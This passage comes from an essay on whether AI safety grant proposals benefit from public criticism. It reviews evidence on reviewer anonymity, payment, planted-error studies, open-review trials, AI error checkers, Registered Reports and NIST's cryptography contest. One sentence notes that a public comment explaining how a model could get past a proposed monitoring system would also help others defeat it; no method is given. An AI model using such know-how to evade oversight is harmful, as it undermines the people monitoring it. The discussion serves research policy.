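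There is better evidence about discomfort with commenting. Rao and colleagues asked people how they felt about commenting on papers they had neither written nor reviewed. Thirty-two percent were not comfortable doing it, 44 percent would comment only anonymously, and 24 percent were comfortable using their names. A platform that requires real names could therefore lose about three-quarters of its potential critics.

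People seem to have been more willing to comment under their own names in 2013, when ICLR allowed only signed comments. At the time, 45 percent said they commented happily and another 15 percent said they commented despite some discomfort. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have grown warier of signing, perhaps because they can now comment anonymously. But the two surveys asked different questions, and the later one went to people involved in ICLR 2025, so it probably missed some people who avoid open venues.

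Part of the discomfort is fear of retaliation. Mike Tatham, a scientist at the University of Dundee, had posted two comments on PubMed Commons. Below NCBI's notice that the site would close, he wrote that criticising other scientists in public "risks future retribution (either willing or unconscious)", because the same people will review the critic's papers and funding applications. He also despaired at how many papers people in his field knew to be flawed but had never challenged in public.

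When ICLR was setting up its review system, Soergel, Saunders and McCallum expected younger researchers to be especially afraid of retribution for negative reviews (*Open Scholarship and Peer Review*, 2013). But Rao and colleagues found that senior reviewers were about as worried about being identified as junior ones, with about a third of reviewers overall fearing it. Most reviewers said that openness didn't change how critical they were, while about 12 percent said they were harsher at open venues and 6 percent said they were gentler. Among those who most strongly feared being identified, 26 percent said they were gentler and 17 percent said they were harsher. All of these people had agreed to review, so the figures don't measure how many others stayed away out of fear.

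The fear has some basis. In November 2025 someone used a bug in OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews, to collect the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers, and circulated them. A commenter named the reviewers in public comments on 600 papers. ICLR found that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. It froze public comments and reset the reviews to an earlier version. Reviewers' scores help decide whether a paper is accepted, so there is more to gain from threatening them than from threatening ordinary commenters. Still, people who comment anonymously on OpenReview now have reason to doubt that they will stay anonymous.

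Critics in AI safety probably have more reason to be careful than critics in most fields. Hazell estimates that only a few dozen people investigate the field's grants, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Some regrantors also run research or training organisations. A young researcher who criticises a proposal that a regrantor has endorsed may want a job or a grant from the same person next year. The risk may be smaller than it looks, since a good grantmaker should be impressed by an accurate objection, but the critic can't be sure of that and gains little by being right. No survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers what criticism they have kept to themselves.

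Anonymity helps less in such a small field. If only five people know a method well enough to see what is wrong with a plan, readers can narrow down who wrote the objection. Those five may also be competing with the applicant for the same money. Some respondents in Rao and colleagues' study complained that authors use anonymous comments to praise their own papers and that rivals use them to get papers rejected. A funder can check the technical claim in an unsigned comment but can't tell what the critic chose to leave out.

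Some criticism moves to private channels. When grantmaking.ai announced its plans, Chris Leong asked about the downsides but decided to send his detailed thoughts by private message and post them publicly later, because he was curious whether anyone else would make similar points unprompted. This was a sensible way to avoid swaying other commenters, but it left his objections out of the discussion. Two other people commented later, and neither raised any downsides.

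### What applicants risk

Applicants have their own reasons to avoid public platforms, and if they stay away, critics have nothing to read. In *Nature*'s trial, 95 percent of authors did not take part. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 28 percent of authors said they sometimes avoid submitting to conferences that publish rejected papers. More than half of those who explained why mentioned resubmission bias, the tendency of reviewers to judge a paper more harshly when they know another venue rejected it. The next most common worry was that negative comments stay on the record even if they were wrong or the authors have since fixed the problem. Rejected grant applicants face the same difficulty because they will often take the plan to another funder, and AI safety has few funders.

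Some authors also feared being scooped. A proposal is easier to scoop than a paper because the applicant hasn't done the work yet. A well-staffed laboratory could read a good idea and finish the experiment before a lone researcher's grant arrives. A donor who only wants the result may not mind, but the researcher will, and may leave the most original part out of the next application, which would make it harder to criticise usefully.

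Other details are too dangerous to publish because they are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. Suppose a team wants to test whether an AI model would help a novice make a pathogen. A critic needs to see the questions and the scoring method to judge whether the test measures this, but the questions and model answers might help the novice. Criticism can be hazardous too. A comment explaining how a model could get past a proposed monitoring system would help the applicants fix the system, but it would also help anyone else defeat it. Manifund refers sensitive projects to other funders, and grantmaking.ai let applicants keep certain details private. Both policies are reasonable, but they keep public critics from examining some of the projects where a design flaw could do the most damage.

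In April, grantmaking.ai had not yet solved the problem of harm from public criticism, and both remedies Brooks suggested have drawbacks. An AI filter could remove abuse and might now also catch many mistaken technical claims, but it would struggle with objections that depend on details the applicant has kept private. Showing criticism only to verified funders would spare an applicant public embarrassment, but funders' opinions matter most to the applicant. The platform would also leave anyone who asked out of its database. Brooks thought the risks were manageable "with effort and iteration".

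### Paying for criticism

Payment might persuade busy people to read a proposal. According to Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, only two published field experiments have changed reviewers' incentives in a working review system.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly assigned referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to different terms. Referees with the usual six-week deadline accepted 67.6 percent of invitations. Those with four weeks accepted 64.1 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When the journal also offered a $100 gift card for meeting the four-week deadline, acceptance rose to 72.0 percent. The median report took about 48 days with the six-week deadline, 36 with the four-week deadline and 27 with the gift card. A fourth group had six weeks but was told that the journal would post referees' turnaround times by name. They accepted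 only 61.1 percent of invitations, so even this mild publicity seems to have put some people off.

In the second experiment, Cotton and colleagues (2025) offered $250 for a completed review at *Critical Care Medicine*, whenever it arrived. They alternated paid and unpaid fortnights for six months. In the paid fortnights, 50 percent of invitations produced a review (206 of 414), compared with 42 percent (127 of 301) in the unpaid ones. Because they changed the offer for everyone at once instead of randomising each invitation, other differences between the fortnights could explain some of the gap.

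Neither experiment found a measurable change in editors' ratings of review quality. An overall rating could miss a small increase or decrease in the number of flaws paid reviewers found, but there is no sign that payment made people read more carefully or attracted worse reviewers.

The extra reviews cost about $1,650 each. *Critical Care Medicine* promised $250 for each of the 206 reviews, but judging by the unpaid fortnights, about 175 would have come in anyway, leaving only about 31 extra. On the invented odds above, $1,650 is more than twice what a careful reading of a $15,000 proposal would save, and about a sixth of what it would save on a $200,000 one. On a platform where almost nobody comments for free, fewer payments would go to people who would have commented anyway, so each extra review could cost closer to $250.

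These results support paying chosen people to finish a review more than rewarding comments from anyone. In both experiments, an editor had already picked someone qualified. Boudreau concludes from the wider literature that evaluations depend mainly on who does the reviewing and much less on incentives. An open offer of money doesn't control who responds, and people who write many quick comments could earn the most. The budgets that grantmaking.ai offered its best commenters are prizes, and neither experiment tested prizes. A specialist with time for only one review might reasonably doubt that it would win anything, even if it were good. A firm deadline costs almost nothing, and in the first experiment it sped up reports by 12 days.

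Payment also does little to protect critics from retaliation, since $250 would not make up for a lost job offer. A platform could pay critics, publish their comments anonymously, and have its staff check their qualifications and conflicts of interest. Soergel and colleagues suggested that a trusted party could hold the names of authors and reviewers and reveal them once a decision is made. Revealing the names of AI safety grant reviewers even then would restore much of the risk, because a reviewer may need the same people's support in the next round.

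## How many flaws reviewers find, and whether openness helps

Qualified reviewers may still miss flaws in a proposal. The best estimates of how often this happens come from planted-error studies, in which researchers insert errors into a paper and count how many the reviewers report. The main studies used medical papers, so applying their results to grant proposals takes some guesswork.

### Errors found and missed

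In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight errors, with the authors' permission, into a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had recently accepted. The errors included statistics that contradicted one another and conclusions that misread the findings. The researchers sent the paper to about 420 of the journal's reviewers and got 221 reports back, which mentioned two of the errors on average.

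Baxt and colleagues (1998) ran a harsher test at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where three of them were editors. They wrote a paper about an invented trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The fictional researchers chose each day's treatment by flipping a coin at midnight, measured pain on a scale that nobody had validated, and drew conclusions that their statistics didn't support. According to Boudreau, the 203 reviewers who sent in reports missed 68 percent of the major errors and 75 percent of the minor ones. Two months earlier, the journal had told its reviewers that it would soon evaluate their performance, so they had some reason to be careful.

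The largest study is Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, which used 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and they found about three of the nine major errors at best, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on predatory publishing. Soon after a short training course, reviewers found about three major errors, compared with two for the untrained group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Only two of the ten studies included grant reviewers.

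Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. A typical reviewer seems to report between a fifth and a third of the serious problems in a paper.

These figures probably understate what reviewers notice. Researchers can count only the errors that reviewers report, and a reviewer who has found two fatal problems may not bother to list the rest. Boudreau also points out that the *Annals* sent its migraine paper to nearly everyone on its roster, while an editor would normally have picked people who knew the subject. A grant platform that relies on volunteers may get a specialist or someone closer to the average *Annals* reviewer.

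The figure could be higher or lower for proposals than for papers. Proposals are shorter, so a reader is more likely to finish one. But many of the planted errors were visible on the page, such as two inconsistent numbers, whereas the flaw in a proposal is often something the applicant left out. A reader will notice that only if they know what should be there.

### Missing most errors and still rejecting the paper

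Only 15 of the 203 *Annals* reviewers recommended accepting the migraine paper, even though they missed 68 percent of the major errors. A reviewer needs only one good reason to reject a paper. If a reviewer has an independent 32 percent chance of noticing each of ten major errors, the chance of missing all ten is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2 percent, so 98 percent of reviewers would find at least one. In reality, careful reviewers find several errors and careless ones find none, so the share who find at least one would be somewhat lower, which fits the 7 percent who recommended acceptance.

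Similarly, about three-quarters of the *BMJ* reviewers in the untrained group recommended rejecting a paper in which they had found, on average, only two of the nine major errors.

Boudreau takes these results as evidence that peer review works better than its critics think. If three *Annals* reviewers had voted on the migraine paper, a majority would have accepted it less than 2 percent of the time. But the researchers never sent out a version without the errors, so nobody knows how many reviewers would have rejected the paper anyway, perhaps because they found it dull.

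The result also depends on the paper having ten major errors. A proposal from a competent team may have only one. The proposal for the imaginary lie detector for language models, described earlier, could have a clear budget, sensible statistics and a good literature review, and still be useless because every lie in its data follows an instruction to lie. Reviewers would have one major error to find instead of ten, and going by the *Annals* figures, about two-thirds of them would miss it. Planted-error studies are therefore good evidence of how well reviewers stop sloppy work, but weaker evidence of how well they stop careful work with a central mistake.

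Counting rejections also doesn't show whether reviewers identified specific flaws, which matters more for grants than for journals. A reviewer can sense that a plan is weak and score it low without saying exactly why. This may protect the funder's money, but the applicant can't fix the experiment's design without knowing what is wrong with it.

### What more readers add

If one reader usually misses a flaw, the natural remedy is to add more readers. Suppose each reader has a 25 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the rate in Godlee's study. If readers are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss it is 0.75ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. That is 58 percent for three readers and 94 percent for ten.

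This is too optimistic, because 25 percent is an average over flaws, and some flaws are much easier to see than others. Suppose instead that each reader has a 45 percent chance of seeing each of half the flaws and a 5 percent chance of seeing each of the rest. One reader still finds a quarter of them on average. But ten readers find only 70 percent, because the first few find most of the easy flaws and the others mostly find the same ones again. In an extreme case where half of the flaws are invisible to everyone in the field, no number of readers from that field will find more than 50 percent.

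| Readers | All flaws equally easy to find | Half easy (45%), half hard (5%) | Half visible (50%), half invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 49% | 44% |
| 5 | 76% | 59% | 48% |
| 10 | 94% | 70% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 82% | 50% |

The figures are invented, but the simple formula overstates how many flaws two or more readers will together find whenever some flaws are easier to see than others.

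Readers check a conclusion less closely when they like it, which is one source of shared blind spots. In 1977 Mahoney sent 75 behavioural scientists versions of the same paper with different results, each containing the same kind of deliberate contradiction. According to Boudreau, about 71 percent of reviewers noticed it when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, but only 31 percent did when the results supported it. With 67 reviews spread over five versions, the exact percentages mean little. Still, if most commenters on an AI safety platform share a belief about which research directions are promising, they will tend to make the same mistakes. A platform might then gain more from one sceptic with a different background than from five more readers who share that belief.

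How readers are spread across proposals matters as well as how many there are. Comments on open platforms cluster on a few controversial papers, as the journals' experience showed. Suppose five proposals each have one flaw, and five people will each read one proposal, with a 25 percent chance of finding its flaw. If all five read the same proposal, they have a 76 percent chance of finding its flaw and will miss the other four. If each reads a different proposal, they will find 1.25 flaws on average. A platform that can ask people to read particular proposals should therefore find one reader for each before finding a fifth for any.

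A tenth reader is unlikely to find a flaw that the first nine missed, but is as likely as the first to raise a mistaken objection. The headline results of the planted-error studies include how many errors reviewers caught, but not how often they raised mistaken objections. A funder would need both numbers to know whether a long comment thread was worth reading.

### Trials of openness

None of this requires the review to be public. The case for openness is that reviewers work harder and behave better when others can see what they wrote. Several journals have tested this in randomised trials of open peer review, where "open" means revealing reviewers' names.

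The *BMJ* ran a series of trials, each more open than the last. In the first, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans told reviewers each other's names and found no difference in review quality large enough for editors to care about. In the next, reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues picked two reviewers for each of 125 papers. They asked one, chosen at random, to be identified to the authors and kept the other anonymous. Two editors who didn't know which reviewers had been asked to be identified then scored the reviews from 1 to 5 on qualities such as attention to method and use of evidence.

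The third trial most resembles a public platform. By then the journal's reviewers already signed their reports to authors. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, told half of the reviewers that their signed reports might also appear on the *BMJ*'s website. These reviewers learned this only after agreeing to review. The journal posted reports only for papers it accepted, so criticism of rejected papers stayed private.

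The *British Journal of Psychiatry* ran a similar trial in a smaller field. Of the 322 reviewers it invited, 245 agreed to take part, knowing that authors might be told their names. The journal then decided at random whether each of their reviews would be signed.

| Trial | Who would see the name | Reviews | Quality score, more open vs less open | Refusals | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
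| *BMJ*, 1999 | Authors | 226 | 3.09 vs 3.06 | 35% vs 23% | About the same |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | Authors | 354 | 3.35 vs 3.14 | 11% refused in advance, 13% didn't answer | 123 vs 99 minutes |
| *BMJ*, 2010 | Any reader of the website | 471 | Differed by 0.04 | 55%, before reviewers knew their group | 182 vs 157 minutes |

The *BMJ* had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 points wouldn't matter to an editor, and no trial found a difference close to that. Reviewers who signed at the psychiatry journal scored higher by half that threshold, a difference that chance wouldn't easily explain. They were also more courteous, though the unsigned reviews were already fairly polite.

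In the psychiatry trial and the 2010 *BMJ* trial, reviewers in the more open group spent around 25 minutes longer on each paper, but their reviews were little better. They may have used the extra time to check references, or to word criticism that strangers or colleagues would read. A volunteer on a grant platform would spend the same extra time.

The refusals are hard to interpret. Only the 1999 trial compared refusal rates between groups, and the 12-point difference was barely larger than chance might produce. The 55 percent refusal rate in the 2010 trial covers both groups, because reviewers had to agree to take part before they learned which group they were in. Nobody who had agreed dropped out after learning that their report might go online. Those who agreed may have been people who didn't mind publicity and perhaps already wrote careful reports, which would make the effect of publicity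 look smaller than it is.

A platform can use the 1999 figures to estimate how requiring reviewers to give their names would affect the number of flaws found. If 77 percent of people accept an anonymous invitation and find a quarter of the flaws, each invitation has a 19 percent chance of finding a given flaw. If only 65 percent accept when they must give their names, they would have to find 30 percent of the flaws to match that. Godlee's planted-error study suggests that they wouldn't, because reviewers who were assigned to sign their reports found no more errors than those who were left anonymous.

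Losing reviewers who refuse open review may matter less than these figures imply. At the psychiatry journal, those who declined to take part in the trial kept reviewing anonymously, and their reviews scored only 2.78. But this comparison wasn't randomized, and reviewers in the trial may have tried harder because they knew about it. In AI safety, where only a handful of people may understand a method, a hasty review from one of them could be more useful than a polished one from someone else.

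### What the trials add up to

In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues combined the randomised trials published by mid-2015. Naming reviewers raised the quality of their reports by 0.14 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, based on the spread of scores in the 1999 *BMJ* trial. The pooled estimate also suggested that reviews took longer, though it was compatible with no difference. They left out the 2010 trial because reviewers in its control group already signed their reports, so their figures don't measure the effect of posting reviews on the web.

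The effect on recommendations was larger. Named reviewers had 0.56 times the odds of recommending rejection, so if anonymous reviewers would reject half of a set of papers, named ones would reject 36 percent. Results varied a good deal between trials. At the psychiatry journal, recommendations to reject fell from 33 percent to 18 percent. Reviewers may have softened their verdicts because the authors would know who had written them, or anonymous reviewers may reject too casually and signing may make them reconsider. The trials could not show which explanation was right, because nobody knew which papers deserved rejection.

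Softer verdicts could be a problem for funders even if the reviews are just as good. A critic might describe a missing control group, then play it down by concluding that the project is still worth funding. Funders would do better to ask for the technical objection and ignore the recommendation.

Van Rooyen and her colleagues acknowledged in 1999 that their scale measures the content and tone of a review but not its accuracy. A detailed, constructive review could therefore score highly even if its argument was wrong. Five of the seven openness trials that Bruce and colleagues identified used versions of this scale, and four of the seven took place at the *BMJ*. Godlee's is the only one of the seven that counted planted errors.

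Some weaker evidence is more favourable to openness. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, describes an analysis of journals with optional signing, where signed reports were 15 percent longer on average. But reviewers who have done a thorough job are probably more willing to sign, so openness may not have caused the difference. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found that reviews at a journal with named reviewers scored about 5 percent higher than those at a journal with anonymous ones. The two journals covered different subjects, and other differences between them could explain a gap that small.

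A platform can also publish comments without naming the people who wrote them. The phrase "open peer review" tends to cover both publishing reviews and naming reviewers, but *The present and future of peer review* separates the two. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 18,525 reviews at five journals that began publishing their reports. They found that publication did not significantly reduce people's willingness to review. The study compared the periods before and during the change, so its evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, but it suggests that reviewers object more to being named than to having their comments published.

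The *BMJ*'s experience gives little support to the fear that open criticism would damage relationships. The journal gave authors and reviewers a card for confidentially reporting any harm from its openness, and received one report in nearly five years. But AI safety is a small research community, and Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans noted that feuds are more likely in such communities than in general medicine, where reviewers come from a very wide pool.

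All of these trials changed the conditions for reviewers whom an editor had already chosen. None of them let uninvited experts comment on a proposal before a funder decided. The small effects are therefore a reason to doubt that openness makes reviewers more diligent, but the trials don't test whether it brings in new reviewers. Even if publicity makes no one more careful, a public platform might help by reaching a specialist whom the funder would never have thought to ask.

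### Boudreau's three claims applied to grants

Boudreau's synthesis draws three conclusions from 52 published experiments in working review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies. Boudreau warns that most of the experiments weren't designed to support general lessons, and few involved grants.

Changes in procedure seem to affect what reviewers do more than what they decide. Paying them, for instance, produces more and faster reports with no measurable change in quality. When the *Annals of Neurology* let its editors reject weak papers without outside review, the average decision took 18 days instead of 48. The journal accepted 9.5 percent of papers under the new system and 12.5 percent under the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Boudreau estimates that a trial would have needed about 1,700 papers in each group to detect such a difference reliably,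 and the trial had 351 in total. Some of the apparent stability in reviewers' decisions may therefore be due to experiments too small to detect a change.

Grant review also provides an exception. In two competitions at Harvard Medical School, Lane and colleagues (2022) gave reviewers fabricated scores and attributed them to other reviewers. Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.75 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.43, although the fabricated scores contained no information about the proposals. A platform that displays early ratings could therefore change reviewers' scores substantially without helping them find any flaws. The lower rejection rates among named reviewers also suggest that procedure can affect judgment.

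In an experiment at the Academy of Finland, two panels assessed the same 65 medical proposals. After discussion, their scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale for 26 percent of the proposals. Averaging the scores that members gave before discussion reduced this to 14 percent. Agreement is a poor measure of success for public scrutiny, though, so this result is a weaker reason to skip discussion than it is often taken to be. If a member of one panel noticed a fatal flaw and convinced the others, while the second panel missed it, discussion would have improved the first panel's judgment even though it made the panels disagree more.

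Boudreau's next conclusion, that evaluations depend mainly on who does the reviewing, has better support. Some of the evidence comes from a trial at a Spanish medical journal, *Medicina Clínica*, which randomly assigned some papers an additional statistical reviewer. Papers with ordinary reviews improved by about 4.5 points on a scale of reporting quality, and those that also had a statistician improved by 9.1. Giving reviewers a checklist made almost no difference. When Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with an earlier one at the same journal, adding a statistician improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations. This is the clearest improvement in their analysis, though it can't be compared directly with the 0.14 for naming reviewers, which measured the reviews instead of the papers.

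These papers got an extra reviewer as well as a specialist, so some of the benefit may have come from having one more reader. The trials also measured how well authors reported their work, and a clearly described experiment can still be badly designed.

In a recent trial at three *BMJ* journals, adding a specialist reviewer affected editors' decisions. Rethlefsen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 400 literature reviews to normal peer review or to normal review plus a librarian expert in search methods. Editors were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject a paper after the first round if it was in the librarian group. The revised papers in that group were not measurably better, and the researchers concluded that librarians hadn't improved reporting. Boudreau disagrees, and argues that the librarians may have exposed weak papers, which editors then rejected before anyone could score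 the revisions. This is plausible, though we can't tell from the trial whether the rejected papers deserved it. Specialists were also scarce, and editors sometimes had to send eight or more invitations to get one librarian.

AI safety funders should therefore look for reviewers with the particular skill that a proposal's method depends on. A proposal to detect lies from a model's activations, for example, needs a reviewer who has trained probes, and perhaps a statistician. A specialist may find more flaws but still score the proposal too harshly or too generously overall.

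Boudreau's last conclusion is that review is better at filtering out bad work than at ranking good work. When the US National Science Foundation had proposals reviewed a second time, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, so they agreed substantially but far from perfectly. Boudreau argues that most of the disagreement in such studies concerns proposals near the funding cutoff. In support, he cites a study of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, but elsewhere he describes the proposals in that study as uniformly high quality. The reviewers in that study barely agreed, which fits the claim that ranking good proposals is hard, but if the proposals were all good, the study can't also show that reviewers reliably recognise bad ones.

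Review also fails when nobody reads closely. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of a fabricated cancer study to 304 open-access journals. The study lacked basic controls, and 157 journals accepted it. In a later test, researchers submitted an article already published in *Nature* to biomedical journals, and about 95 percent of the 308 that responded rejected it. Some may have done so for reasons other than recognising the article.

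Private grantmakers already reject most hopeless applications, so public scrutiny can add most on proposals that look good enough to pass that filter but have a serious flaw. Boudreau's evidence doesn't directly cover such proposals. As with the bad papers, the flaw may be obvious once somebody has stated it, but as with the good ones, only a few people may be able to spot it.

### AI systems as error finders

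An AI system could read every proposal on a platform, including the dull ones, and has no career that criticizing them could harm. Boudreau thinks machines could now catch many of the errors planted in the migraine paper, and expects automation to help most with filtering, where the necessary knowledge is already written down.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of them, about the same share as human reviewers find of deliberately planted errors. Only 6 percent of the problems o3 reported matched a known error. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had yet reported, so the false alarm rate was probably below 94 percent.

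Later that year, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues published *To Err Is Human*. It tested a checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that looked for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Human experts examined 316 of the problems it reported and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. Most were fairly minor. The two studies used different papers and different definitions of an error, so the gap between 6 and 83 percent doesn't measure progress. Both tested models that are now more than a year old, and current ones are considerably stronger, so these figures are better treated as a minimum.

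Whether a checker saves time depends on how many of its complaints are false alarms. If an expert needs ten minutes to assess each complaint, finding one real error takes nearly three hours when 6 percent of the complaints are correct, and 12 minutes when 83 percent are. Posting unfiltered complaints on a public page would pass this work on to applicants, who would have to answer each one in front of their potential funders.

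AI can also help human reviewers instead of replacing them. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system gave private feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. The system looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore its suggestions, but 27 percent of those who received feedback revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with authors.

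The trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show whether the feedback helped reviewers find more of them. But it suggests that a grant platform could privately prompt a commenter who writes "the evaluation seems weak" to say which comparison is missing and what result would resolve the concern. That would give the applicant a specific objection to answer.

The checkers had finished papers, with equations to recompute and results to compare. A proposal for an experiment has few of these, and a model has to judge whether the planned result would mean what the applicants say it would. A platform could cheaply measure how well a model does this by removing the control group from some sound past proposals and giving the model both versions. The altered versions would show how often it detects the missing control group, and the originals would show how often it wrongly flags a sound design.

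## Criticism before the work begins

Most of the evidence on how well reviewers find errors comes from finished papers. If a reviewer notices that a finished experiment had no control group, the researchers can only admit it or start again. A grant applicant can still add one, usually with much less work. Critics can also point out flaws in time to fix them at journals that review a study's plan before the researchers collect any data. The same is true in contests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which publishes proposed cryptographic methods and lets anyone attack them before it picks a standard.

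### Registered Reports

A Registered Report is an article that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists.

In the first stage, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, which would normally make up the opening half of a paper. Reviewers judge whether the study could answer the question, and the researchers revise the plan. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. In the second stage, the researchers do the study, add the results and a discussion, and send the paper back for a shorter review.

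Reviewers can change a lot in the first stage. *Registered reports in forensic science* mentions better statistical models and larger samples as examples. A reviewer of the imaginary lie detector could ask for the bargaining game, and the journal could withhold acceptance until the team added it. After acceptance, the authors can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval. *Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution* explains that journals differ in how they treat larger departures from the plan.

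Reviewers therefore have leverage that a commenter on a grant page lacks, because authors want acceptance and can get it by fixing the plan. But an editor picks the reviewers, and the public usually has no part in the first stage, although some journals post accepted plans online. Registered Reports therefore provide evidence about when criticism should come, but little about whether it should be public.

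Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review pairs of psychology and neuroscience papers, drawn from 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. In half of the pairs, the two papers shared a first or corresponding author or came from the same journal, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. The reviewers rated each paper on 19 criteria: eight before seeing the results, seven after seeing them and four after finishing the paper. Registered Reports scored much higher on the rigour of their methods and analysis and on overall quality. The ordinary papers didn't score higher on any criterion, including novelty and creativity, which some people had expected the format of Registered Reports to discourage.

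The reviewers did not know which papers were Registered Reports, according to *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine*, so the format's reputation shouldn't have swayed them. The bigger problem is that authors choose the format. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose it, and any researcher may save it for their best-planned study. The sample also leaves out plans that reviewers rejected or authors abandoned. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) rightly calls the study observational. The centre promotes the format, and several of the study's authors worked there. A randomised trial would address the self-selection, and Nosek's *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (2022) requested funding for one.

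Registered Reports also produce far fewer positive results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the Registered Reports. They think a plausible reason is that the format reduces false positives and publication bias, the tendency of failed studies to go unpublished. Researchers may also use Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt, and some use them to repeat other people's experiments, as a large cancer biology project did in *eLife*.

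The 44 percent is good evidence that researchers report more failures when a journal has already promised to publish. Funders could easily misread it as a sign that reviewers had improved the designs, but a study with a broken measuring instrument will often find nothing too.

Neither study compared the plans that authors first submitted with the ones that journals accepted. Journals should have both versions on file, so someone could count the changes and ask experts which design they would rather fund, without telling them which came first. For now, some of the support for the format comes from people who have used it. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, which describes the *eLife* project, argues that expert critique improves experiments before anyone runs them, instead of just pointing out errors afterwards.

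Some funders and journals have tried reviewing plans together, so that researchers apply for a grant and for in-principle acceptance at the same time. *Demystifying Open Science* presents this mainly as a way to save researchers from writing two applications. It could also improve study design, because reviewers can ask for changes before the funder has paid for anything. The journal also commits to publishing the results even if they are disappointing.

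A fixed plan suits the lie detector, whose value depends on one test, but would suit exploratory work badly. For example, Neuronpedia switched from a game to research tools, which would have been far more than a minor change under the rules for Registered Reports.

### How outsiders broke Rainbow and SIKE

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. In December 2016 NIST asked researchers for replacements. It accepted 69 of the 82 candidates they submitted and posted them online for anyone to attack. It cut the list to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) explains why NIST kept or dropped each of the remaining candidates.

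Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in about a hundred variables, and anyone who could solve them could forge a signature. The owner of the secret key knows a hidden structure that makes the equations easy to solve. Ding and Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005, based on a simpler scheme called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV). They added layers to UOV's hidden structure, which made signatures shorter and faster to check.

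Researchers published several attacks on Rainbow in the early years, but work on new ones stalled after 2008 until the NIST contest revived it. In October 2020, Beullens (2020) announced two new attacks in *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, a post to NIST's public mailing list. The better one reduced the security of Rainbow's smallest version by 20 bits, which made it about a million times easier to break. Beullens concluded that Rainbow no longer met NIST's requirements, but the Rainbow team argued that it did. The answer depended partly on how to account for the memory that the attack would need.

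A third attack by Beullens ended the argument in 2022. It makes random guesses until one reveals part of the hidden structure, after which the rest is easy to find. One guess in 15 succeeds, and a laptop needs about three and a half hours to test each, so the attack takes 53 hours on average. Beullens called the paper *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. The 53 hours applies to the version that the team submitted in the second round. The slightly larger third-round version would take about 256 times as much work, or a year and a half on the same laptop, though an attacker could use more machines. NIST dropped Rainbow because a version large enough to be safe might have no advantage over UOV.

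SIKE lets two people agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Each person takes a secret walk through a huge network of mathematical curves and announces where it ended. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same place, whose location becomes their key. For this to work, they must also publish some extra information about their walks.

Jao and De Feo proposed the protocol underlying SIKE in 2011. Other researchers had used the extra information to weaken some variants, but not SIKE itself. On July 5, 2022, NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round, calling it promising but in need of further study because it was relatively new.

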